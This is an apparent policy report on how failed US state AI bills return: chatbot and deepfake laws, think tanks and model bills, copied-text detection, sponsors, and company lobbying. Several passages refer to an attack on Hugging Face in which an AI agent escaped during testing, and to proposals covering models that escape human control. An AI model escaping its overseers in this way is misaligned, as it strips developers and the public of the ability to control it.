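| Setzer's death (2024) | Laws on disclosing that a chatbot is a machine | SB 243, filed in January 2025 |
| Raine lawsuit (August 2025) | SB 243 and AB 1064 were close to their final votes | Both passed in September; Adam's Law followed in 2026 |
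| OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack (July 2026) | Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Newsom's September order and the December bills |

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's audit law for frontier models on July 6, 2026, fifteen days before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The attack therefore cannot have prompted that law or the earlier ones in California and New York. Legislators wrote all three to prevent disasters that had not occurred.

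The attack could still explain why outside checks and a shutdown requirement, both part of the vetoed SB 1047, returned to California when they did. Without it, Newsom would have had less reason to ask for them in his last months in office.

Only some of the provisions in the December bills respond to the attack. Faster incident reports, and risk assessments before a company uses a model internally, address the risk of an agent escaping during testing, as one did in the attack. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports another proposal that addresses this risk, which would make developers criminally liable when their models escape human control. The limits on self-improving AI respond instead to a forecast. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of Secure AI Project, supported AB 1 and SB 27 on the ground that full recursive self-improvement might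 begin in 2027. The attack on Hugging Face involved no such self-improvement, but it made warnings about losing control of AI easier to believe.

Some bills did not follow an incident. Around the start of 2026, Padilla proposed a four-year moratorium on toys containing companion chatbots. OpenAI and the toymaker Mattel had signed a partnership but had not yet produced a toy together.

Some harms also attract little legislation. When Newsom signed SB 243, Jodi Halpern, a professor of bioethics at Berkeley, mentioned reports of serious harm to people with delusional disorders and of deaths among older people with cognitive impairment. SB 243 requires a protocol for suicidal users of any age, but the much stronger 2026 law protects only those under 18. Legislators can restrict what children use without having to defend restricting adults, and older victims have had no campaigner like Garcia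 or the Raines.

The order of events does not prove that an incident caused a bill, because an author who already wants a bill will look for an incident to illustrate it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 2023* (2026), cited several high-profile cases of self-harm and suicide, but by then the bill's authors had been working on chatbots for more than a year. Starting from bills also leaves out incidents that never led to one. A fairer study would start from a list of reported harms, such as the public AI Incident Database, and count how many led to a bill within a year or two.

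### Why deepfake laws came faster

Legislators have responded more readily to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. In 2025, deepfake bills passed about twice as often as AI bills in general.

The federal Take It Down Act shows how quickly a failed bill on sexual deepfakes can return and pass. In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, made fake nude images from her photographs with AI and spread them. She and her mother took the case to Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced a bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House did not vote on it before the Congress ended. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it in January 2025. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on May 19.

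The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Berry could say exactly what had happened to her and who had done it. Most states already punished people who shared real intimate images without consent, so legislators only had to extend a familiar offence. The main burden falls on the person who publishes the image, and few companies would defend publishing such images. Some digital rights groups warned that people could misuse the 48-hour rule to remove lawful material, but they objected more to the procedure than to the aim.

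Election deepfakes had less clear victims and a more contested remedy. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared an altered video of Vice President Kamala Harris, and Newsom said he would soon sign a bill against such material. The legislature had been considering one, AB 2839, since February, and the incident helped to publicise it. Newsom signed it in September, but a federal judge blocked most of it about two weeks later on free speech grounds. Despite the publicity, the law was still legally weak because it restricted political speech, which American courts protect strongly. Harm to a voter who sees a misleading video is also hard to prove.

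Legislatures can also return to deepfakes after passing a law on them. California added protections against deepfake pornography in October 2025, according to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025). The 13 children's bills that Newsom signed in September 2026 included another on altered or AI-generated material depicting child sexual exploitation. These measures extended existing laws, so their sponsors did not have to win the original argument again.

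Chatbot bills fall between bills on sexual deepfakes and bills on frontier models. They have identifiable victims, but chatbots are also useful to many children, so legislators must decide how much to restrict them. The Hugging Face attack had a corporate victim and no reported injuries, and some of the proposed remedies would control how fast the whole industry develops AI. If clear victims and narrow remedies matter as much as the deepfake laws suggest, California should find it easier to pass the new rules on incident reports and testing than the limits on computing power.

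## What part do privacy and policy think tanks play in drafting?

Think tanks and advocacy groups make AI bills easier to write and copy, which is one reason similar texts appear in so many states. Some groups openly write whole bills. The Future of Privacy Forum, which drew the fiercest criticism, hosted legislators' meetings and commented on their bills, but the evidence Senator Ted Cruz published against it does not show that it wrote any of them.

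### Four kinds of help

A convener arranges meetings for legislators and brings in experts to brief them. The legislators may then write very different bills, or none at all.

An organisation can also supply definitions for several states to share. If every state means the same thing by "developer" or "high-risk", a company can work out which of its products the laws cover, even where the duties differ. Definitions determine who is left out of a law, so proposing one can matter as much as proposing a duty.

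Witnesses testify about a text that already exists, usually in public, so outsiders can compare what an organisation asked for with what legislators changed. A witness's connections may be harder to see. In a 2019 investigation with USA TODAY and the Arizona Republic, the Center for Public Integrity described a lawyer who had testified in at least 13 states for a model bill that made it harder to sue over asbestos. He also helped lead a task force at the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), the conservative group of legislators and companies that produced the bill, and in several states nobody told the legislators about that link.

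A think tank saves a legislator the most work by writing a model bill, because the sponsor then only has to fit the text into the state's existing laws and find supporters.

### Why part-time legislators rely on outsiders

The average state legislator has 4.4 staff, compared with 36.7 for the average member of Congress, according to *The State of State Legislatures* by State Innovation Exchange, a progressive group that writes model bills itself. Part-time legislators earn an average of $11,553, so most need another income. An entire part-time legislature has an average of 160 staff, compared with 1,250 for a full-time one, according to older figures in NCSL's *Full and Part Time Legislatures*. Few of those 160 people are likely to know how an AI developer tests a model or how an employer uses the model's scores.

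Good Authority's *ALEC has tremendous influence in state legislatures. Here's why* mentions an Oregon legislator who called ALEC a great resource in 2012. His only staff were his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week outside the session.

*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) tested whether such shortages affect how many model bills a state passes. The study combined a 1995 survey of legislators with a leaked ALEC document listing 231 state laws from that year based on the group's models. In the statistical model, a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy, compared with campaigning and helping constituents, would pass 14 ALEC bills, while one whose legislators spent the most time on policy would pass about two. The median state passed three.

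Conservative legislatures also passed more ALEC bills, and the difference between well-staffed and poorly staffed legislatures was largest in conservative states. Hertel-Fernandez draws on Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff's theory that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them. On this view, a model bill does more to save a sympathetic legislator time than to change what the legislator wants. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, recalled that he would take ideas home from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

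ALEC also supplied witnesses and answered research questions, between 100 and 200 a month in the early 1990s. One organisation could therefore give a legislator the bill, the arguments for it and someone to defend it at the hearing.

States can build some of this expertise themselves. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 states with an official committee on AI, 18 of which have published reports. It cites research that found states with such committees more likely to pass consumer protection laws, although a state that wants a law is also more likely to set up a committee. A committee's report gives legislators an alternative to a think tank's account of the problem, but it usually appears too late for a bill planned for the current session.

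### The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group

Senator James Maroney of Connecticut first described plans for a multistate group on AI in May 2023, and more than 60 lawmakers from over half the states began meeting that September, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. The idea grew out of earlier work on state privacy laws. Technology companies had complained about having to follow a different law in each state, and Maroney hoped that early cooperation on AI would prevent the same problem.

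The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, became the convener of meetings for state legislators. Its chief executive wrote in *2025 May be the Year of AI Legislation* (Polonetsky, 2025) that several state lawmakers had asked it to do so. He described state legislators as "often under-resourced" and said the meetings gave them access to experts from universities, companies and advocacy groups.

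In October 2023, Axios reported that about 90 legislators and staff from roughly 30 states were meeting every two weeks to produce a bill template with aligned definitions and broad rules that any state could use as a starting point. Maroney said he hoped the group could "develop some good model legislation" for individual states to adapt.

The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) announced that by October 2024 the group had over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states. Any state legislator, official or current staff member could join. Some sessions included outside experts, and others were only for lawmakers and their staff. The steering committee had ten legislators, three of them Republicans, and an official from California's privacy agency. Four of the legislators authored major automated-decision bills: Maroney, Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, Giovanni Capriglione of Texas and Michelle Maldonado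 of Virginia.

That December, 62 legislators from 32 states signed an open letter published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They planned to release draft model bills by the beginning of January 2025 and collect comments at online sessions. They wrote that a bill drafted by some members was not necessarily endorsed by the others. They agreed that strong privacy laws should be the basis of AI policy, that people should know when AI makes an important decision about them, and that humans should be able to oversee such systems. In late January, the Consumer Federation of America, an alliance of consumer groups, noted that a multistate group of legislators had held a session that week.

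The signers included Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of California and Alex Bores of New York, so people who wrote several of the most persistent AI bills had a common forum to compare failures. But members did not necessarily agree on a text. Bores's RAISE Act covers frontier models and has little in common with Maroney's work on discrimination, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, did not sign the letter.

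### Senator Cruz and the Future of Privacy Forum

In early 2025, opponents of state AI laws began attacking the Forum on social media and in an opinion article. Polonetsky replied on February 25 in a statement that also announced that the Forum was withdrawing from the working group. He wrote that false impressions of the group could damage the Forum's reputation for being nonpartisan.

On April 7, after the withdrawal, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, sent Polonetsky a letter demanding documents. The table compares the charges in that letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025) and in the committee's accompanying press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, with what the Forum had said in January and February.

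| Subject | Cruz | The Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | It had a point of view and promoted state laws against AI bias | It was a neutral facilitator, and legislators set the agenda |
| Drafting | Texts in Virginia, Texas and Colorado came about with its "assistance" | It did not draft bills or press legislators to take any particular approach |
| The Texas bill | It was a "key player" in creating the bill | It played no role, and Capriglione worked with the Texas Public Policy Foundation |
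| Money | It used federal grants to advocate for state AI laws | Over 90% of its funding was private, and no grant paid for its work on state legislation |

Cruz's evidence on drafting was weak. To support the claim that legislators had introduced bills reflecting the Forum's priorities, the letter cited the Forum's written testimony on Connecticut's SB 2, which Maroney had already filed, and a commentary the Forum published after Colorado's law had passed. The letter also listed the Virginia, Texas and Colorado texts as "state AI laws", although Virginia's governor had vetoed that state's bill two weeks earlier and the Texas bill had not passed.

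The letter did request better evidence: the names of everyone at the Forum who had worked with the group, a list of meetings on AI since January 2024, and the names of those who attended. Drafts or emails from those meetings could show whether a phrase came from the Forum's staff or from a legislator.

"Assistance" is also vague. A legislator who discusses definitions with the Forum's lawyers and then writes a bill has received assistance, even if nobody at the Forum wrote any of it. The Forum denies drafting bills, but it could still have influenced them considerably. Polonetsky hoped the conversations would lead to "more convergent approaches", which they would be unlikely to do unless they affected what legislators wrote.

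In the disagreement over Texas, Polonetsky said Capriglione wrote the bill with help from the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group once led by Brooke Rollins, President Trump's agriculture secretary. Capriglione had described his local hearings and consultations at one of the foundation's events. Polonetsky had an obvious interest in naming a conservative group, but his claim was specific, and Cruz's letter did not address it. Capriglione also sat on the working group's steering committee, so he could have taken ideas from both.

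Cruz had a firmer basis for one complaint about the grants. In February 2024 the Forum said in a press release that awards from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy would advance President Biden's executive order on AI. After Trump revoked the order, the Forum changed the release's title to refer to privacy technology. Cruz's letter linked to an archived copy of the original. The change shows that the Forum wanted to distance itself from Biden's policy, but it does not connect the grants to any state bill.

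Private funding answers the charge about taxpayers' money but raises a question about neutrality, since the companies the laws would regulate have an interest in the wording. The Consumer Federation of America called Virginia's vetoed bill "extremely weak" and said it would have set a dangerous standard. This criticism does not show who wrote the bill, but it makes it hard to describe the text as simply a list of what consumer advocates wanted.

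### A new host at Princeton

Seven months after the Forum withdrew, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy started the State AI Policy Forum, which first met on September 26, 2025. According to *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025), a steering committee of legislators would guide the choice of topics and an academic council would advise. Attendance was by invitation, and participants could use what they heard but not reveal who said it.

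The earlier group was open to any state legislator and aimed to produce draft bills. Princeton's organisers said their new forum would focus on "knowledge building rather than outcomes". That focus makes the forum harder to accuse of writing legislation, but less useful to a legislator who wants a draft bill to introduce. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* described the forum as a fresh start and quoted a question about how to proceed in "a climate that doesn't want us to do this work".

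Confidential meetings let legislators admit that they do not understand a subject or that a bill is in trouble. Confidentiality also makes it harder for outsiders to trace where a later bill's wording came from.

### Model bills with named authors

Some privacy groups avoid hidden authorship by signing their work. *State Data Privacy Act* (Fitzgerald, Oates and colleagues, 2024) is a complete model bill that lists its four authors and their email addresses. Two worked for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, and two for Consumer Reports. The bill covers personal data in general, but privacy and AI bills overlap. In 2025, for instance, Connecticut used a privacy law to let people opt out of some automated decisions.

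The two groups called the bill a compromise. EPIC's *The State Data Privacy Act* (2024) explains that they started from Connecticut's privacy law, although EPIC considered it far too weak, because industry recommended it to other states most often. It adds that an earlier, different framework had come close to passing in Vermont and Maine but failed, and that many legislators had said they would rather strengthen laws they knew. The new model kept the familiar structure and added stronger protections.

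In April 2025, the groups revised their model's rules on when a company should know that a user is a minor, to reflect what other states had done. By then, a Massachusetts legislator had filed a bill, H78, based on the model.

Model bills for children's online safety have spread faster. EPIC released its Model Age-Appropriate Design Code in February 2026. Legislators had introduced versions in Georgia and Kansas by the middle of the month, and a Kentucky version followed soon after, according to EPIC (2026). The code bans certain design practices for children and makes large companies check whether their features encourage compulsive use. Kansas legislators also introduced the People-First Chatbot Bill, which EPIC had written with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay. NCSL lists Kansas among the ten states whose legislatures are most part-time, so its use of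 two ready-made bills fits Hertel-Fernandez's findings. However, Georgia and Kentucky are not on that list.

Another coalition had promoted its own Kids Code in several states for years. It wrote a more detailed model for 2025, then added chatbots for 2026, according to Pluribus News' *Chatbot risks prompt expansion of Kids Code bills*. On December 3, 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Privacy, Child Safety Groups Pitch Model Bill to State Lawmakers* reported a separate model bill by EPIC and the youth-led campaign Design It For Us. The bill would ban addictive features and require privacy protections by default. It leaves out some of the stricter rules on age checks and content moderation that free speech groups had objected to in other bills.

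Model bills return independently of any one legislator. A legislator learns mainly from what happened to one bill in one state, while the organisation behind a model bill can see it fail in committee in one state and in court in another, then offer everyone a new version before the next session. If the original sponsor has lost interest, the organisation can look for another.

### ALEC's models for lighter rules

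Groups that want fewer rules on AI use the same method. ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act*, from 2024, would create a state office to look for laws that hold back AI development and for gaps in existing law. The office would also list how state agencies use AI and which state rules already apply to AI, and would run a "learning laboratory", a form of regulatory sandbox. The act is based on the assumption that a state should find out what its current laws cover before adding new duties.

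Utah's 2024 AI law contains a similar office and laboratory. ALEC's sister organisation, ALEC Action (2025), recommended Utah's approach to Virginia's governor when it urged him to reject the bill on automated decisions. A learning laboratory in a later bill is therefore not enough to tell whether the bill came from the Utah law or from ALEC's model.

ALEC has since added more model bills, and its 2026 toolkit offers seven, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). One is a Right to Compute Act, which would limit states' power to restrict the use of computing. The toolkit's contents page (ALEC, 2026) also lists a bill to clarify that anti-discrimination law is neutral about technology and another against AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The anti-discrimination bill offers legislators who are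 worried about biased hiring tools an alternative to Maroney's approach.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance announced in *Taxing Bias* (2025) that it had drafted a bill to stop states from taxing AI unfavourably, and that ALEC's legislators and private members had voted to adopt it as a model in July 2025. Hertel-Fernandez cites New York Times reporting that ALEC's private members had sometimes blocked drafts that most of the legislators in a task force supported. EPIC's advocates and ALEC's companies can both give a legislator a ready-made bill, but only ALEC makes legislators and companies members of the body that approves it.

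ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit* says that many states have laws or proposed bills similar to its model legislation, but legislators who favour light regulation could have reached the same ideas without ALEC.

### How researchers detect copied bills

The 2019 investigation compared nearly a million state and federal bills with known model texts. It found that at least 10,000 bills introduced over eight years were almost entirely copied, and that more than 2,100 of these became law. That is about 21%, while MultiState estimates that under 15% of state bills in general become law. The comparison is rough because organisations choose subjects and states where they expect to succeed.

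Sponsors often did not know where the text they had copied came from. Of the more than 50 sponsors reporters interviewed, half knew the text was a model bill, while 20 did not know its source or said they had written at least part of it. Five insisted the work was their own even though several passages matched a model bill nearly word for word. One Pennsylvania representative had signed on to 72 such bills. Pennsylvania legislators circulate short memos to find cosponsors, and the memos need not say who wrote the text.

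Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, measured copying between states. They collected nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, and compared each adopted text with those adopted earlier. Their measure, cosine similarity, turns each bill into a list of word counts, A and B, and calculates:

similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

The top line multiplies the two counts for each word and adds the results. The bottom line adjusts for the length of the lists. If one text uses "notice" twice and "audit" once, and another uses "notice", "audit" and "employer" once each, the top line is (2 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 1) = 3, the bottom is √5 × √3 ≈ 3.87, and the similarity is about 0.77. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0.

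The method ignores word order, so "An employer may sue a worker" and "a worker may sue an employer" would score 1, although they give the right to sue to opposite parties. It is good at finding bills worth comparing, but someone still has to read them.

The researchers' main statistical model predicted that a bill in California, which has the most professional legislature, would be 20.7 points less similar to an earlier state's law, on a scale of 0 to 100, than a bill in New Hampshire, which has the least professional. A different index of professionalism put the gap at about 14 points. Lack of money for staff seemed the most likely reason for the gap, but that result did not hold up in an alternative statistical test. States were also more likely to adopt a policy if an interest group had written model legislation for it. All 12 policies in the study had already spread to several states,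 so it offers little evidence about model legislation that no state adopted.

Copying a bill can also copy its mistakes. Hansen and colleagues mention a Missouri bill that the governor vetoed because it cited the wrong federal law, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model. Even without an obvious mistake, a copied law may suit its new state less well. Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022) reports Joshua Jansa's finding that copying reduced the success of organ donor registration laws by about 12%, although states still got most of the benefit from having the law. If the same happens with AI laws, quick copying will lead to more amendments later.

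In earlier research, described in an article for the LSE (2015), Jansa and Kristin Garrett found that legislators tended to borrow from interest groups' models rather than other states' laws on the two issues they studied. The bills on automated decisions seem to have spread differently. Pluribus News reports that Maroney's failed Connecticut bill became the model for Colorado's act, and the long passages they share support that account.

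### "Consequential decision" in three states

Connecticut's SB 2 of 2024, Colorado's act of the same year and Virginia's HB 2094 of 2025 all regulate "consequential decisions". All three define these as decisions with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer, and list the subjects covered.

Colorado's definition covers decisions about the cost or terms of a service as well as whether to provide it, while Virginia's refers only to providing or denying the service. If an AI system led a bank to approve a loan at a higher interest rate, Colorado's definition would clearly apply, but a Virginia bank could argue that it had not denied the customer anything. Virginia also left out essential government services and added parole and marital status.

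The term "consequential" decisions is weak evidence of who wrote these bills. Bauer-Kahan's AB 331 used it in January 2023, eight months before the multistate group first met, and by 2024 a legislator could have taken it from many other state bills.

The definition of algorithmic discrimination is better evidence. Connecticut's 2024 bill covered a system that "materially increases the risk" of unjustified treatment. Virginia's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* covers only the use of a system that "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact". Colorado's act uses the same wording. Both definitions also protect people with limited proficiency in English, an item unlikely to appear in two lists by chance. This suggests that Virginia's drafters worked from Colorado's act or a text descended from it, and *Victory in Virginia* calls the bill "modeled after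 the Colorado AI Act". The same article quotes Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, who considered Virginia's version narrower but similar in structure.

The wording and dates suggest that the text moved from Connecticut to Colorado to Virginia, with changes at each step. Maroney, Rodriguez and Maldonado all sat on the same steering committee, so they could have shared text directly. The Forum's staff may have suggested some of it, but the bills would look about as similar if they had not.

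### Authorship and survival

Researchers need evidence from outside a bill's text to establish who wrote it. Drafting files, emails and earlier versions are the most useful. In 2019, reporters found an email in which the office of Wisconsin's Assembly Speaker asked the legislature's lawyers to draft an attached document "as stated". The attachment was a model bill from the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank. Pennsylvania's official drafting office often copies from model bills itself, so even a bill drafted by public employees can contain an outside group's language.

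Shared text can also suggest the wrong author. A bill based on the EPIC and Consumer Reports template will contain long passages from Connecticut's privacy law, which industry recommends. Software that compared only the wording might link the bill to the companies that EPIC was trying to restrain. EPIC's announcement is more reliable evidence in such cases, although an organisation benefits from claiming that legislators use its work.

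A common text helps legislators file a bill more than it helps them pass it. Virginia's version passed the state Senate by only 21 votes to 19, according to CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, and the governor then vetoed it. Connecticut's never reached a House vote, Colorado replaced its act before it took effect, and Capriglione rewrote the Texas bill. Legislators can share definitions across states, but each still needs a governor willing to sign. A recognisable template may even make the bills easier to oppose, because national groups such as ALEC Action can use the same arguments in every state.

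Parts of a template can outlast the bill that introduced them. Connecticut's SB 5, which passed in 2026, dropped the duty of care that had defined SB 2 but still used "substantial factor" to decide when an employer must give notice. Maldonado also planned to bring back a scaled-back version of the Virginia bill in 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare*. Legislators in both states could keep the definitions and debate the duties next session.

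## How do advocacy groups, companies and campaign money affect which bills return?

Advocacy groups do much of the work of reviving failed AI bills, while companies and trade groups mostly affect how strong the next version is. Both sides also spent money on the 2026 elections. The legislator who wrote New York's frontier model law lost a race for Congress in which the two sides spent over $20 million, but within six months California legislators had filed much stronger bills.

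### What a sponsor does between sessions

Only a legislator can file a bill in California, but the idea often comes from a sponsoring organisation. The sponsor usually suggests the text, finds a legislator to author the bill, arranges witnesses and letters of support, and helps the author negotiate with opponents. The legislature records sponsors publicly. For example, the California Senate's (2025) final analysis of SB 53 lists three advocacy groups under "Source".

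When a bill fails, the group that sponsored it can use the months before the next session to study the veto message, agree with its allies on which provisions to keep, and draft a new version. The group can work on one subject for as long as its donors fund it, while the legislator who introduced the bill may have as many as 34 others and must leave the legislature after 12 years.

The table shows who sponsored California's main frontier model bills, according to the California Senate for SB 1047, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee for SB 53, and Newsweek for the bills of December 2026.

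| Sponsor | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | AB 1 and SB 27 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Economic Security California Action | Yes | Yes | – |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Yes | – | – |
| Secure AI Project | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attorney General Rob Bonta | – | – | Yes |

Encode, a youth-led group formerly called Encode Justice, has been involved more consistently than any of the three legislators who wrote these four bills.

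The sponsors treated SB 1047 and SB 53 as parts of one effort. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) called Governor Gavin Newsom's signing of SB 53 the end of a "multi-year campaign". The group's main interest was the power of large technology companies, and its statement on the Assembly vote, *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025), put public access to computing power ahead of the safety rules. This helps explain why CalCompute, the public computing cluster, survived from one bill to the next, since a coalition is easier to hold together when each member has a provision of its own to defend.

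Staff also carried over from one campaign to the next. In 2024 Nathan Calvin argued for SB 1047 on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for a research group concerned with catastrophic risk, according to the public broadcaster KQED. By October 2026 he was Encode's general counsel. The Action Fund had dropped out as a sponsor, but the campaign could still draw on his experience of the SB 1047 negotiations.

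The argument for the bill changed more than its supporters did. In 2024 Calvin pointed to the worries of eminent scientists and said people could support the bill without finding the most dramatic scenarios plausible. In July 2025 Encode AI (2025) said that Wiener's amendments followed the advice of Newsom's own expert group, and described the new approach as "trust-but-verify". Newsom would find the group's recommendations harder to reject because he had asked for them.

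### Unions, children's groups and the attorney general

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 7, the No Robo Bosses bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, and unions campaigned for its narrower successor. Labour groups also supported two bills from other groups, SB 1047 and SB 53. Unions can offer politicians campaign workers and the endorsement of a large membership, which few AI safety groups can. They used that leverage when Newsom was deciding on their AI bills in 2026.

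AB 25, a new bill by Assemblymember Chris Ward, would limit employers' use of workers' personal information to train AI that could replace them. Newsweek notes that it resembles a bill Ward carried in the previous session.

Common Sense Media, the children's group behind the vetoed chatbot bill AB 1064, gained its bargaining power over OpenAI by filing a ballot measure. But an organisation that controls a measure can compromise on other people's behalf without their agreement, as some of the group's allies complained.

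Unlike other sponsors, Bonta enforces SB 53, the law that AB 1 would amend. His lawyers can tell legislators which existing duties are too vague to enforce, and he doesn't need donors to keep sponsoring bills. But because he is suing OpenAI, companies can argue that he is asking the legislature to write rules against a defendant in his own lawsuit. He told Newsweek that AB 1 was "vitally needed to reinforce safety controls for frontier AI models".

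### The case against the bills

Opponents of SB 1047 included the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress, venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, and several large developers. They objected partly to the bill's cost. CalChamber (2024) also called its duties "confusing and infeasible", citing a requirement in an early version that developers determine a model was safe before they began training it. Before training, there is no model to test, so a developer could only predict what the model would be able to do.

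The AI researcher Andrew Ng told KQED that start-ups would have to pay lawyers, auditors and consultants "to guard against purely hypothetical risks". Legislative staff answered that the bill would not create exorbitant costs for start-ups, and called basic risk assessment the "bare minimum" to expect of the industry, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final bill's cost thresholds excluded most start-ups, and a company large enough to be covered could afford legal advice. Ng's argument is stronger for small firms that build on other companies' models, because they could lose access if those companies became more cautious about releasing models.

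The AI Alliance, a group founded by IBM, Meta and others to promote open AI development, said California's SB 1047 would "lower access to the field's cutting edge". Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* collected this and other objections, including some from individual scientists and founders. Many of those people would never have trained a model large enough for the bill to cover, so the opposition extended beyond the companies that faced fines.

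Opponents' other main argument was that Congress should set the rules. CalChamber agreed that safe development was important but considered it a federal matter. Companies do face costs if states define the same terms differently. But Congress had passed no frontier AI law, so waiting for federal rules meant having none, which made the argument less convincing.

### What opponents won

Opponents got most of what they wanted on SB 1047, first through amendments and then through the veto, but they had to bargain on SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright, while CalChamber and other trade groups took an "oppose unless amended" position, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A group that takes this position lets the bill's author know that changes might end its opposition, so the position is more useful for shaping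 a bill than for defeating it.

The September 2025 amendments to SB 53 are best known for removing audits and cutting the maximum penalty to $1 million. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists three quieter concessions:

- A company is not liable for a false statement that it made reasonably and in good faith.
- Companies no longer have to publish their assessments of models they use only internally.
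- Cities and counties cannot write their own rules for frontier models.

The last of these gave companies a single set of rules within California, as they wanted Congress to do nationwide. But the main trade groups had not achieved their first aim, which was to keep the state from regulating AI safety at all. Within a year, New York and Illinois had laws too.

### How the companies' positions moved

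OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the federal government should regulate frontier models. A year later, the company suggested in a letter to Newsom that California accept compliance with federal or European standards. SB 53 eventually included a similar option for federal standards.

In June 2026 OpenAI, which had earlier opposed a strong state law, published its own proposal for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal specified how it would override state law "far more fully" than its methods for measuring risk or its standards for assessors.

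Anthropic began closer to the supporters of SB 1047. In July 2024 it asked for changes to the bill, including narrower powers to sue before any harm had occurred, and Wiener accepted several of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But he added that "we are not certain of this" and that parts of the bill still seemed "concerning or ambiguous", according to the encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

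On July 7, 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans, with $100 million in annual revenue as a possible threshold. The company argued that "rigid government-imposed standards would be especially counterproductive" because testing methods went out of date within months, Axios (2025) reported. Two days later, Wiener announced amendments to SB 53 with similar requirements and the same revenue figure. The similarity shows that the bill had come near to what a leading developer would accept, though the dates are too close for one text to have inspired the other.

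Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), it praised the law for leaving developers free to choose their own safety measures. By June 2026 it wanted to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation", according to Quartz (2026). Its new framework, announced in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would give governments legal authority to block dangerous deployments. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that Anthropic also said Congress should not override state law unless it enacted something at least as strong.

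Other companies have also come to accept some regulation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation by August. In December Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that industry standards "aren't enough on their own".

The Illinois law shows how a change in companies' positions can help a bill spread. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Sens. Looney, Duff, and Maroney Praise Illinois Passage of Tough A.I. Law* (2026) called the law tough and "industry-supported", and urged Connecticut's legislature to follow it in 2027. One of the three senators, James Maroney, had his own bills fail twice after business groups objected. A legislator who copies a law that developers have accepted can expect less resistance, at least from those developers.

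### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company stood by the draft at first. Its spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, quotes the company as saying the draft represented its June framework.

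The draft would let the Commerce Department stop a model only by persuading a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

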